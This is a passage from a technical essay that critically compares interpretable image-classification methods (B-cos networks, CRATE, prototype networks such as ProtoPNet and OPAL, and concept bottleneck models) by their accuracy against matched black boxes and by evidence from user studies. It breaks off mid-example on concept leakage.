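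The transformers seem to show the opposite, since the tiny model loses a lot of accuracy and the large ones lose almost none, but their baselines are weak. The standard base-sized transformer scores 75.3% after 90 epochs, while DeiT3-B, a model of about the same size, reaches 83.6%. The gap of 0.9 points under the short schedule might not stay that small under DeiT3-B's better one.

Böhle and colleagues also compare their networks with standard ones trained without biases, and in that comparison the B-cos ResNet-101 is 6.2 points more accurate. This doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a network interpretable, because a black box can use biases, and removing them is part of what makes an exact sum possible.

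The cleanest test of the constraint is in Böhle and colleagues' first paper, which changed only $B$ in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 93.5% at $B=1$, rose slightly to 93.8% at 1.25, and then fell to 93.2% at 2 and 92.4% at 2.5. The explanations got better at locating the right object as $B$ increased. A little alignment did not reduce accuracy here, and more reduced it by about a point, which is a real but small trade-off. The early B-cos networks also took up to 60% more time to train and run.

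B-cosification avoids most of the training. Arya and colleagues noticed that an ordinary network is already a B-cos network with $B=1$ and biases. B-cos networks take six colour channels (red, green, blue and the complement of each) so that the weights can be displayed in colour. Arya and colleagues therefore split each colour weight in the first layer into two halves, one for the colour and one, with its sign reversed, for the complement, which leaves every prediction unchanged. They then set $B$ to 2, deleted the biases and trained the network further. In a test on ResNet-18, phasing the biases out gradually gave about the same accuracy and made the explanations somewhat better at locating the right object, but the researchers deleted the biases at once because this was simpler.

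On average across twelve networks, the converted models scored 2.5 points higher than B-cos models trained from scratch, and they matched those models' accuracy in about a fifth of the training time. The speed-up ranged from 1.4 to 9 times, but the two largest transformers with convolutional layers in front never matched the accuracy of the versions trained from scratch. Five of the twelve converted networks scored higher than the black boxes they were converted from. But these five were trained for up to 90 more epochs than the black boxes, so the result doesn't show that interpretability improved accuracy.

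Conversion lowered the accuracy of the longer-trained ResNet-50 from 80.9% to 77.3%. Arya and colleagues count this as a gain of 1.4 points over training from scratch because they compare it with a B-cos network trained for 90 epochs, but a B-cos network trained for 600 epochs scores 79.5%. Conversion therefore produces a decent B-cos network from existing weights with little compute, but it does not yet keep all the accuracy of a strong one. The same procedure also works on CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, where the converted model came closer to the original's accuracy than an earlier method of imitating CLIP did.

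### What the weights look like

Because the weights align with the input, Böhle and colleagues can display them as a colour picture. When the network classifies a photograph correctly, this picture often looks like the object cut out from its background. The same calculation works for any unit inside the network. In one layer of a DenseNet-121, they found units that responded to wheels, faces or eyes across changes of colour and size, and checked the first 100 images for each unit by hand. Several other units responded most strongly to watermarks, which a developer would consider a fault.

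This gets closer to showing *what* the network detected than a heatmap does. Böhle and colleagues tested it by arranging nine images of different classes in a grid and computing how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the right image. The share was 90% for the B-cos ResNet-50, compared with about 27% for integrated gradients on the standard network and 11% for random highlighting. Grad-CAM also did well, though its maps are much coarser. However, the test only measures whether the evidence falls on the right image, so it doesn't show whether a person could tell which property of a fox's ears mattered.

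*B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the method to graphs, argues that the sum has meaning "beyond formal exactness" because each unit responds strongly only when its weights match its input. The paper makes no such claim for ordinary networks. This is a fair answer to the complaint that any ReLU network has an exact sum. It explains why the weights resemble something, but not why a person must be able to recognise what they resemble.

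Böhle and colleagues found that some of their networks had learned to use the edge of the image as a substitute for the missing biases. The edge raised the score of every class, and features of the object then lowered the scores of the wrong ones. The explanations accurately showed this strange strategy, so they looked strange too, mostly highlighting the border of the photograph. The researchers fixed this by changing the training targets to encourage positive evidence from the object, which suggests that exactness and readability have to be designed separately.

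On medical images, the exact maps may look worse than approximate ones. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) measured how much different maps overlapped with the areas annotators had marked. The networks' own B-cos maps scored between 2.3% and 5.4%, while Grad-CAM, which is approximate, scored 9.2% on a standard network and about 13% on a B-cos one. The B-cos maps are finer and may cover only part of a marked area, so low overlap doesn't make them wrong. But a doctor comparing the two might well prefer the Grad-CAM map, as the crowd workers did when they compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM.

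### Layers derived from an objective

A network can also be written out in a different sense, by giving every layer a stated purpose. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, derived a transformer called CRATE from the goal of making the patch vectors $Z$ compact and well organised. The objective is to maximise

$$R(Z)-R^c(Z)-\lambda\|Z\|_0$$

The first term estimates how many bits it takes to store all the vectors to a given precision. The second estimates how many it takes when the vectors are described using a set of learned subspaces, each with only a few dimensions. The last is the number of non-zero entries multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A high value means that the vectors are spread out overall but lie close to a few simple subspaces and have few non-zero entries.

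Each layer of CRATE takes two small steps towards this goal. The first moves the vectors in the direction that reduces $R^c$. Yu and colleagues show that, after some approximations, this step has almost the same form as attention in an ordinary transformer, but uses one matrix in place of three. The second step makes the vectors sparser and replaces the small network that a transformer normally applies to each patch. The mathematics fixes the form of each layer, and training on labelled images then sets the subspaces and other matrices in the usual way.

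Trained networks behave roughly as the derivation predicts. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), an account of this approach, reports that each layer consistently lowers the measures of compression and sparsity as an image passes through.

Yu and colleagues described CRATE's performance as very close to that of standard vision transformers. A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers reported a "significant performance gap" in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024). With 16-pixel patches, the base-sized CRATE scored 70.8% on ImageNet and the base-sized vision transformer 84.0%. The comparison isn't matched, since the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, and CRATE has far fewer weights at the same nominal size. But going from the base to the large CRATE model added only 0.5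 points.

Yang and colleagues blamed the sparsifying step, which had an eighth of the weights of the part it replaced. They tested their changes on a version with 32-pixel patches, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which started at 68.5% accuracy. Enlarging the step's set of patterns added 5.3 points. Using one set of patterns to encode a vector and a different set to rebuild it added another 2.0, and a shortcut past the step brought the total gain to about 8 points. They called the new design CRATE-α.

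With 8-pixel patches, CRATE-α reached 83.2% accuracy at base size and 85.1% at large size, so making the model larger now helps. The base model is 0.8 points below the standard transformer's 84.0%, but it cuts each image into four times as many patches, which usually improves accuracy and takes much more computation. The gap would probably be wider if both models used patches of the same size.

Yang and colleagues say that the changes preserve CRATE's mathematical interpretability. This is easy to accept for the larger set of patterns, which brought most of the gain, because the step still solves the stated problem. It is less convincing for the separate encoding and rebuilding patterns, which added 2 points by relaxing the constraint that a vector be encoded and rebuilt with the same dictionary. Without that constraint, the method no longer follows the derivation and looks more like the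 ordinary network that CRATE was meant to replace.

CRATE's equations explain why a layer has the form it does, but not why the network called a particular bird a sparrow. The subspaces have no names, and CRATE doesn't list how much each part of the image contributed to the answer. Yang and colleagues point instead to the features of trained CRATE models, which trace the outlines of objects although nobody trained the models on outlines. The longer version of the CRATE paper, also titled *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), studies the meaning of these features through what it calls "post hoc interpretability". Checking a single prediction would therefore require the same kind of tools for CRATE as for a black box.

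## Networks that compare image parts with stored examples

A birdwatcher explaining why a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow might point out that its head looks like those of other clay-coloured sparrows. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a network that works in a similar way. It compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which are stored feature vectors that each come from a patch of a training image. Rudin is one of its designers, and networks of this kind are an important part of her case that a vision model can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

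### From patches to a class score

ProtoPNet keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary backbone, such as ResNet-34, and adds two layers of 1 by 1 filters. For an image of the usual size, the output is a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each vector represents one part of the image. The network also stores ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for CUB-200, and each prototype is a vector of the same length.

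To find out whether the image contains something like prototype $p_j$, the network measures the squared distance from $p_j$ to each of the 49 vectors $z$ and converts the smallest one into a similarity:

$$g_j=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. Because only the closest vector counts, a head prototype can match a head anywhere in the picture. The class score is then a weighted sum of the similarities:

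$$s_c=\sum_j w_{c,j}\,g_j$$

Here is an invented case with three prototypes and two species, using natural logarithms and $\epsilon=0.0001$:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a clay-coloured sparrow | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Wing of a clay-coloured sparrow | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Head of a Brewer's sparrow | 0.30 | 1.5 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.9 + 2.4 = 6.3 and Brewer's sparrow scores 1.5. The network therefore predicts a clay-coloured sparrow. The explanation uses the same sum. For each prototype, it shows the user the training photograph the prototype came from, the matching part of the new photograph and the number of points added. CAM would also mark the head, but it wouldn't show another bird's head for comparison.

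This sum is exact, so ProtoPNet has the faithfulness that Rudin asks for, at least from the 49 vectors onwards. The layers that turn pixels into those vectors are as opaque as those in any other deep network.

### Training the prototypes

Training needs only the species labels, not labels for heads or wings. In the first stage, Chen and colleagues fix the last layer's weights at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. They then train the backbone and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong predictions, they add two terms. Write $d_j(x)$ for the distance from prototype $j$ to the closest vector in image $x$. For $n$ training images $x_i$, the terms are

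$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_{j\,\in\,\text{own class}}d_j(x_i)^2,\qquad \text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_i\min_{j\,\in\,\text{other classes}}d_j(x_i)^2$$

A small clustering term means that every training image has some part close to a prototype of its own species. A very negative separation term means that every part of the image is far from the prototypes of other species, which discourages prototypes of things that many species share, such as a patch of sky.

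At this point the prototypes are free vectors that can't be viewed as images. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest vector from any training image of its class, so each prototype is now exactly the vector of part of a real photograph. Moving the prototypes could change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead.

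Finally, they refit only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero. With the original weights, the sparrows in the example would score 5.6 and −1.7, and part of the case for the clay-coloured sparrow would be that the bird in the image doesn't look much like a Brewer's sparrow. Chen and colleagues wanted explanations that rely less on such negative evidence.

### Accuracy on matched backbones

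Chen and colleagues cropped the CUB-200 photographs to the annotators' bounding boxes and trained a black-box model on the same crops for each backbone. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021) later retrained ProtoPNet on full photographs and compared it with black-box models and their own variant, Deformable ProtoPNet. All figures below are top-1 accuracies of single models.

| Backbone | Black box, cropped | ProtoPNet, cropped | Black box, full | ProtoPNet, full | Deformable ProtoPNet, full |
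|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | 71.3% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 78.7% | 81.1% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | 74.3% | 79.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 75.4% | 81.2% |

On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet ranges from 2.9 points more accurate than the black box to 3.5 points less accurate, depending on the base network. It is more accurate only with the two VGG networks, whose black-box versions are the least accurate. The best black box scores 82.3% and the best ProtoPNet 80.2%, a gap of about 2 points. Chen and colleagues call the accuracy "comparable", which is fair, but the gap is larger than the variation between their training runs.

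The cropping also helped ProtoPNet more than it helped the black boxes. On full photographs, ProtoPNet loses 3.6 to 4.9 points on the ResNets and DenseNets, excluding ResNet-50. The loss may be larger because a prototype needs only one close match, and a full photograph has more background that could produce a misleading one. Users who have no one to draw boxes around the birds should expect this larger loss.

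Chen and colleagues also added up the class scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones. The combined model reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped photographs. On full photographs, a combination of three models that individually scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% reached 80.8%. They argue that the combined model is just as interpretable because its score sheet has the same form and is only longer. But a longer score sheet is harder to read, and this one has 6,000 prototypes. Combining black-box models usually improves accuracy too, and the paper doesn't test such a combination, so the ensemble results are weak evidence about the accuracy gap.

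### Arranging the prototypes in a tree

In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) aimed to use fewer prototypes. Their ProtoTree is a decision tree with one prototype at each branching point. If $d$ is the distance from the prototype to the closest part of the image, the image goes right with probability $e^{-d}$ and left otherwise, so a closer match makes going right more likely. One path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

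During training, each image goes down every path with some weight, because a network can't easily learn from yes/no decisions. Many of the endpoints don't favour any species, so Nauta and colleagues remove them, along with the prototypes that lead only to them. About 202 prototypes remain, a tenth as many as in ProtoPNet. Users can then follow only the most probable path, which has at most nine prototypes and gives the same prediction as the whole tree for 99.9% of test images.

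This is a big improvement in readability. A person can follow the order of the questions and how the answers lead to a species. Nauta and colleagues even call the model fully simulatable, but no one can calculate by hand how well a chest matches a prototype, since that takes a whole ResNet-50.

A single ProtoTree scores 82.2% on CUB-200, compared with 79.2% for the ProtoPNet that Nauta and colleagues compared it with. But ProtoTree used a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, while that ProtoPNet used a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. When Donnelly and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet with an iNaturalist ResNet-50, it scored 81.1%, so most of ProtoTree's lead seems to come from the backbone.

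Five ProtoTrees together reach 87.2%, close to the 87.5% of the best black box in the paper's comparison, and Nauta and colleagues conclude that their work "questions the existence of an accuracy-interpretability trade-off". The experiment can't support that conclusion, because they compare five trees with one black box and don't report the accuracy of the same pretrained ResNet-50 without a tree. It does show that the tree loses little accuracy relative to ProtoPNet, which uses 2,000 prototypes.

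### Prototypes that change shape

In Deformable ProtoPNet, each prototype consists of four or nine parts, which the network can shift to fit a bird's pose. The best version scored 86.4% on full photographs, and five networks combined scored 87.8%.

Donnelly and colleagues list B-CNN, a black box from 2015, at 84.1% on full photographs. The interpretable model scores 2.3 points higher, but this doesn't prove that interpretable models can beat black boxes by that margin, because the two models have different backbones and different pretraining. The same list includes TASN, which highlights the parts of the bird it relies on but doesn't compare them with examples, at 87.0%.

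Even the comparison with the black-box ResNet-50 looks doubtful. The black boxes become more accurate as the ResNet gets deeper, from 76.0% to 78.7% to 79.2%. ProtoPNet rises from 72.4% to 81.1% and then falls to 74.3%, and Deformable ProtoPNet has a similar peak. Donnelly and colleagues pretrained the ResNet-50 backbone on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and the others on ImageNet. The black-box ResNet-50 seems not to have been pretrained on iNaturalist. If so, most of Deformable ProtoPNet's 7.7-point lead over it comes from pretraining.

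The other six backbones provide better evidence. Deformable ProtoPNet beats the black box on all of them, by 0.4 to 4.8 points, and its best result is 81.2%, against 80.0% for the black box. This supports Rudin's side of the argument, because the models have no obvious difference other than the training method.

A change to the training seems to explain more of the difference than the flexible shapes do. With four parts per prototype, a version whose parts can't move also scores 86.4% on ResNet-50. During training, Donnelly and colleagues artificially raise each image's similarity to prototypes of the wrong species, which forces the network to keep the species further apart. Without this change, accuracy falls by 0.3 to 1.2 points, depending on the other settings. The idea comes from black-box face-recognition networks, so a black-box bird classifier could use it too and might recover some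 of the difference.

Deformable ProtoPNet also changed how the network measures similarity. ProtoPNet uses the distance between two vectors, whereas Deformable ProtoPNet uses the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later ProtoPNeXt project found this switch was the main reason prototype networks reached state-of-the-art accuracy. If so, part of the accuracy gap in the original ProtoPNet results came from a poor similarity formula rather than from the requirement to compare images with examples.

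### Prototypes without stored patches

Some newer networks still use the term "prototype" but no longer store anything from a training image. In PIP-Net, a prototype is one channel of the backbone's output. The channels' values sum to 1 at every position in the image, so a strong response from one leaves less for the others. The network adds up each channel's highest value, using weights that are never negative and mostly zero. To show what a channel means, one looks up the training patches that produce its highest values.

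*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this further by reserving five channels for each species. As in PIP-Net, the channels compete at every position, and the network keeps each channel's highest value. It then compares these values with a fixed target for each species, which has equal values in that species' five channels and zeros everywhere else. Because the targets never change, OPAL needs no projection step and no clustering or separation terms, and it trains in a single stage like an ordinary network. This answers Rudin's complaint that prototype networks are harder to train.

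OPAL matches or beats the black box's accuracy in 39 of 45 comparisons across nine backbones and five datasets, and is never more than 1 point worse. On CUB-200, it raises accuracy from 84.2% to 85.6% with ConvNeXt-Tiny and from 72.6% to 80.8% with ResNet-50.

Some of these black boxes look undertrained. Donnelly and colleagues got 78.7% from a black-box ResNet-50, 6 points more than Carretero and colleagues did. ConvNeXt-Base, the largest of three ConvNeXt models, scores 82.1%, less than ConvNeXt-Tiny, the smallest. Carretero and colleagues trained every model for 30 epochs at the same learning rate, and those settings may suit OPAL better.

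Their test of OPAL's components is more convincing. One version keeps the fixed targets but averages each channel over the whole image, without the competition or the step that picks a single position. It scores 85.0% on CUB-200, compared with 85.6% for the full OPAL. On the other four datasets, the full version is between 0.3 points worse and 1.1 points better. Both versions use the same backbone, targets and training, so tying each piece of evidence to one position apparently has almost no effect on accuracy. The fixed targets account for more than half of the gain over the ordinary black box on CUB-200, and a developer with no interest in interpretability could use them too.

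The OPAL paper also compares eight earlier interpretable networks with a ConvNeXt-Tiny black box. On CUB-200, PIP-Net about matches the black box's accuracy, at 84.3% against 84.2%. ProtoPNet is 5 points below the black box and ProtoTree is 2 points below, but their figures are the original ones from older backbones, so the gaps reflect improvements in backbones as much as the effect of the prototypes.

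### Stronger black boxes and larger datasets

Prototype networks therefore started out a few points behind matched black boxes on birds and have since roughly caught up. Most of the results above, however, use images of 224 by 224 pixels. Nauta and colleagues note in a footnote that black boxes with larger images had already reached 90.4% on CUB-200 by 2019. That is 3.5 points above OPAL's best single result of 86.9%, obtained with a large EfficientNet backbone.

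A prototype network might improve just as much with larger images, so this difference isn't evidence that prototypes reduce accuracy. But someone choosing a model now would still give up accuracy by taking a published prototype network instead of the best published black box.

The results also come from a narrow range of problems. ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, Deformable ProtoPNet and OPAL were designed around closely related classes, such as bird species, car models or dog breeds, and their papers don't report results on ImageNet. On Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy is within 3 points of its black-box counterparts. Donnelly et al. and Carretero et al. also tested on dog breeds, but those photographs come from ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to tell the breeds apart.

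Comparing parts has no obvious reason to fail on ImageNet, where BagNets already do fairly well using only small patches. But ten prototypes per class would mean 10,000 prototypes for 1,000 classes, and the classes don't share a body plan. Every bird has a head and a wing to compare, but it is less clear which parts of a restaurant or a beach should count as typical. ProtoViT brings prototypes to vision transformers, which allows newer backbones, but that alone doesn't settle which parts to treat as typical.

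### What the network counts as similar

ProtoPNet's explanations depend on the user agreeing that two patches look alike. But the network measures similarity between vectors, and it is trained to produce vectors that separate the species, whether or not patches with similar vectors look alike to a person.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a network's similarity scores can differ from human judgments of similarity. After they altered a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the belly of the bird in the photograph. They also trained a ProtoPNet on a mixture of ordinary images and heavily compressed JPEG images. The compression changed the similarity scores even though the pictures looked nearly the same to a person.

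The compression result is more worrying than the altered photograph, because images are routinely compressed, while attacks like the altered photograph are deliberate and work on almost any deep network. If one hospital's scanner saves images differently from another's, a prototype network could match two scans partly because they came from the same machine, yet the explanation would show two patches of tissue. Rudin's X-ray network had the same problem, but it would be harder to notice in a prototype display than in a heatmap over the word "portable".

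The designers of these networks have noticed such mismatches themselves. Donnelly and colleagues say that some parts of their prototypes match image parts that mean something different. Nauta and colleagues found that it isn't always clear why ProtoTree scored an image as similar to a prototype, especially near the top of the tree, where one patch has to divide all 200 species into two groups.

Prototypes reveal some faults clearly. One branch of a ProtoTree distinguished grey catbirds from black terns by a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs mostly appear against sky or water. Anyone reading the tree can see this fault without knowing what to look for. Nauta and colleagues suggest letting a person replace such a prototype with a better patch, but didn't try it.

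A match to a leaf is easy to judge, because it is wrong whatever the network saw in the leaf. When two heads match, the user still has to work out what they have in common, as with the foxes' ears. One proposed fix is to state next to each prototype whether colour or shape mattered most. LucidPPN, from 2025, builds this distinction into the network by processing colour and shape separately. According to figures in the OPAL paper, it scores 81.5% on CUB-200, 2.7 points below the ConvNeXt-Tiny black box and 2.8 below PIP-Net. On cars it scores 3.8 points above the black box. Related bird species often differ in the colour of a particular marking, so separating colour from shape may well reduce accuracy more on birds, but one result on each dataset is weak evidence.

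### Where a prototype is

To show a prototype, ProtoPNet stretches its 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 5% of pixels. The location is imprecise for the same reason as in CAM. A box around a beak doesn't guarantee that the beak produced the match, since the vector at that position may also contain information about the wing or the branch behind the bird.

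Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition*, point out that no complete theory supports reading the location off the stretched grid. Their own network, DProtoNet, finds the location by experiment. It searches for a mask that hides as much of the photograph as possible while leaving the features that matched the prototype nearly unchanged. If $f$ is the network's response at the prototype, $z$ the image region and $m$ a mask value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), the search minimises

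$$\big(f(z)-f(mz)\big)^2+\eta\,m$$

The first part penalises changes in the response, and the second, with a constant $\eta$, penalises leaving parts of the image visible. DProtoNet repeats the search with coarse and fine masks and combines the results, because a single detailed mask can exploit quirks of the network.

DProtoNet also lets each prototype draw on the whole feature map and average over several altered copies of an image. With these prototypes, it is 0.9 to 2.8 points more accurate than ProtoPNet on CUB-200, depending on the backbone. Peng and colleagues say earlier prototype networks lost accuracy because they forced each prototype to have a particular shape in the image.

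The repair in DProtoNet uses one procedure to make the prediction and another to explain it. The paper presents this separation as an advantage, but its drawback is that the part of the explanation that locates the evidence in the image is post-hoc again. Peng and colleagues prove that the mask keeps the regions that matter most, but the proof assumes that separate regions contribute independently to the network's response. Deep networks generally combine information across regions, which is much of the reason they are better than BagNets.

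OPAL has the original problem too. Carretero and colleagues describe the patch at each channel's highest value as the exact evidence for that channel, but they find the patch by scaling up its grid position, as ProtoPNet does, so only the grid position is exact. Putting prototypes on a small-patch backbone like BagNet's would make the patch exact too. Going by BagNet's results on ImageNet, this would probably lower accuracy by several points, so part of ProtoPNet's good accuracy may depend on information that its boxes leave out.

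### How much of the sum a person has to read

A user can't read 2,000 similarities for every photograph. Chen and colleagues' figures show a few prototypes with the highest scores. Soria and colleagues note that ProtoPNet's usual explanation lists ten prototypes, the same number as each class has, and ask how many it would have to list before the prediction is certain.

Their simplest method lists prototypes from most to least similar. An unlisted prototype can have any similarity up to the lowest one on the list. The list is long enough once no possible similarities for the unlisted prototypes could change the predicted class. On CUB-200, this took an average of 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool (which shares prototypes between species) and 18 for PIP-Net, though the number varied a lot between images.

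So showing a user ten prototypes is usually far from enough to determine ProtoPNet's prediction. The test is strict, because it allows for combinations of similarities that might never occur in a real photograph, and a user may be reasonably confident after seeing far fewer than 314 prototypes. But in ProtoPNet every prototype can slightly affect every class, and these small effects add up, whereas most of PIP-Net's weights are zero, so few prototypes affect any one class. Since PIP-Net is about as accurate as a black box on the same backbone, this gain in readability seems to have reduced accuracy very little.

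### Tests with people

Fewer prototypes and better locations are worthwhile only if people can use them. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) used the same tests, with nearly 1,000 participants, to evaluate heatmaps on a black box (Grad-CAM) and networks built to be interpretable (BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree).

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged how likely the prediction was to be correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the right class. For both the interpretable networks and Grad-CAM, the explanations made people inclined to trust even wrong predictions, and people couldn't reliably use them to tell which predictions were correct. When participants rated how similar the prototypes were to the matching image parts, their ratings often differed from the network's.

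ProtoPNet's design helps explain the misplaced trust. The network picks the species whose prototypes best match the image, and the display shows those matches, so even a wrong prediction comes with a row of plausible resemblances. Also showing the prototypes of the second-ranked species might help, since users could compare the two sets of heads and wings. ProtoPNet already computes everything this would need.

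The participants in HIVE were not bird experts, and an ornithologist might notice that a matched wing bar has the wrong colour. The experiments also covered only single predictions. A prototype network could be much more useful to a developer looking through a ProtoTree for suspicious prototypes, like the green leaf, than it was to the people in HIVE. The evidence that prototype networks help people is even weaker for the newest ones. Carretero and colleagues support OPAL's explanations with example pictures and with measures of how consistently its prototypes mark the same labelled part of a bird. OPAL comes second among prototype networks on these measures. Consistency makes a prototype easier to learn, but it doesn't show that a person would catch the network's mistakes.

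## Networks that predict through named concepts

ProtoPNet can show that the network treats two birds' heads as similar, but the user has to work out what the heads have in common. A concept bottleneck puts the explanation in words. It is a layer of human-named attributes, such as "red wing" or "hooked bill", and all information must pass through it before the network predicts the class. This could reduce accuracy, because the network can't use textures that have no name.

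### From image to attributes to class

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) divided a network into two parts. The first, $g$, is an ordinary backbone that turns an image $x$ into one score for each of $k$ concepts. The second, $f$, predicts the class from those scores alone, so the whole network computes $f(g(x))$. They built it by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to $k$ outputs and training each output to match one concept. Every training image needs concept labels as well as a class label, but the trained network needs only the image to make a prediction.

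They compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts from images while $f$ learns to predict the class from the true concept labels, and the parts meet only when someone uses the network. Sequential training fixes $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ actually produces, which lets $f$ adapt to the mistakes in them. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

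$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong classes, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the network can use its $k$ outputs however it likes. It is then a black box with one narrow layer.

### Accuracy on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two problems. The first was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was classifying the birds in CUB-200 using 112 yes/no attributes. The black boxes in the table use the same backbones and data as the concept networks. The knee results show the typical error in the grade (root mean square error), so lower is better.

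| Model | Knee X-rays, error | CUB-200, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Black box with the same layers | 0.441 | 82.5% |
| Black box without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 82.7% |
| Black box also trained on the concept labels | 0.425 | 83.8% |

The bottleneck does not measurably reduce accuracy on the knee images. Radiologists use these same ten concepts to assign the grade, so an image probably contains little else that helps predict the grade.

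On the CUB-200 bird dataset, the joint bottleneck is 2.4 points less accurate than the black box with the same layers. A fairer comparison is with the black box that also trained on the concept labels, which is 3.7 points more accurate than the joint bottleneck and about 8 points more accurate than the independent and sequential versions. Koh and colleagues acknowledge some trade-off on CUB-200 but see none overall.

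They also give a reason why a bottleneck might help when data is short. In a simplified case where every relationship is linear, they compare the estimation error of an independent bottleneck with that of a black box. As the training set grows, the ratio of the two is at most

$$\frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the labels. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and $r=0.1$, the bottleneck has at most 18% of the black box's estimation error. The knee results fit this, because the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the black box. But the calculation assumes that the concepts determine the label apart from noise. It therefore leaves out approximation error, which is the main worry with the birds.

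A bottleneck can also help when the test images differ from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted the CUB-200 birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own type of background during training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The black box reached 37.3% accuracy and the joint bottleneck 51.8%. Several species share an attribute such as a black wing, so that attribute appears against several backgrounds in training, and the network is less likely to rely on any one of them. The experiment is artificial, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to give this protection.

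### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that score and $f$ will recompute the grade. A black-box model has no concept scores to overwrite. Researchers can train a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the model's features, but on CUB-200 this got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottlenecks, and it gives no obvious way to change a single concept inside the network.

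Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups.

The independent bottleneck benefited most from corrections because its second part, $f$, had learned from true concept labels, but it did slightly worse than the others on the knee X-rays before any corrections. Koh and colleagues found a similar trade-off within joint training on CUB-200. Corrections worked better when $f$ received probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded scores, but accuracy without corrections fell from 80.1% to 77.6%. A developer may therefore have to choose between a network that is more accurate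 on its own and one that gains more from an expert's corrections.

No radiologist or birdwatcher took part in these tests, which simulated experts who never misjudge a concept. The CUB-200 corrections are also optimistic because they use attributes assigned to the whole species. The original attribute labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes found in most photographs of that species. A correction therefore gives the network what is typical of the species, even if the particular bird looks different, although corrections were limited to parts visible in the photograph.

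In one case, with a low $\lambda$ on the knee data, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. This suggests that the score for "bone spur" encoded more than the presence of a bone spur, since otherwise the true value should have been at least as useful as the prediction.

### Scores that carry more than their name

The usual explanation is leakage, which is information about the class that passes through a concept score beyond what the concept's name says. Here is an invented example with two equally common birds, a finch and a thrush, that both have red wings. Suppose the network gives "red wing" a score of 0.95 for finches and 0.75 for thrushes, perhaps because the score also reflects the shape of the bill. The last layer gives the thrush a class score of 0 and the finch a class score of $10c-8.5$, where $c$ is the score for "red wing":

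| | Score for "red wing" | Class score for finch | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | 0.95 | 1.0 | Finch |
| Thrush | 0.75 | −1.0 | Thrush |
| Thrush, after a person confirms the red wing | 1 | 1.5 | Finch |

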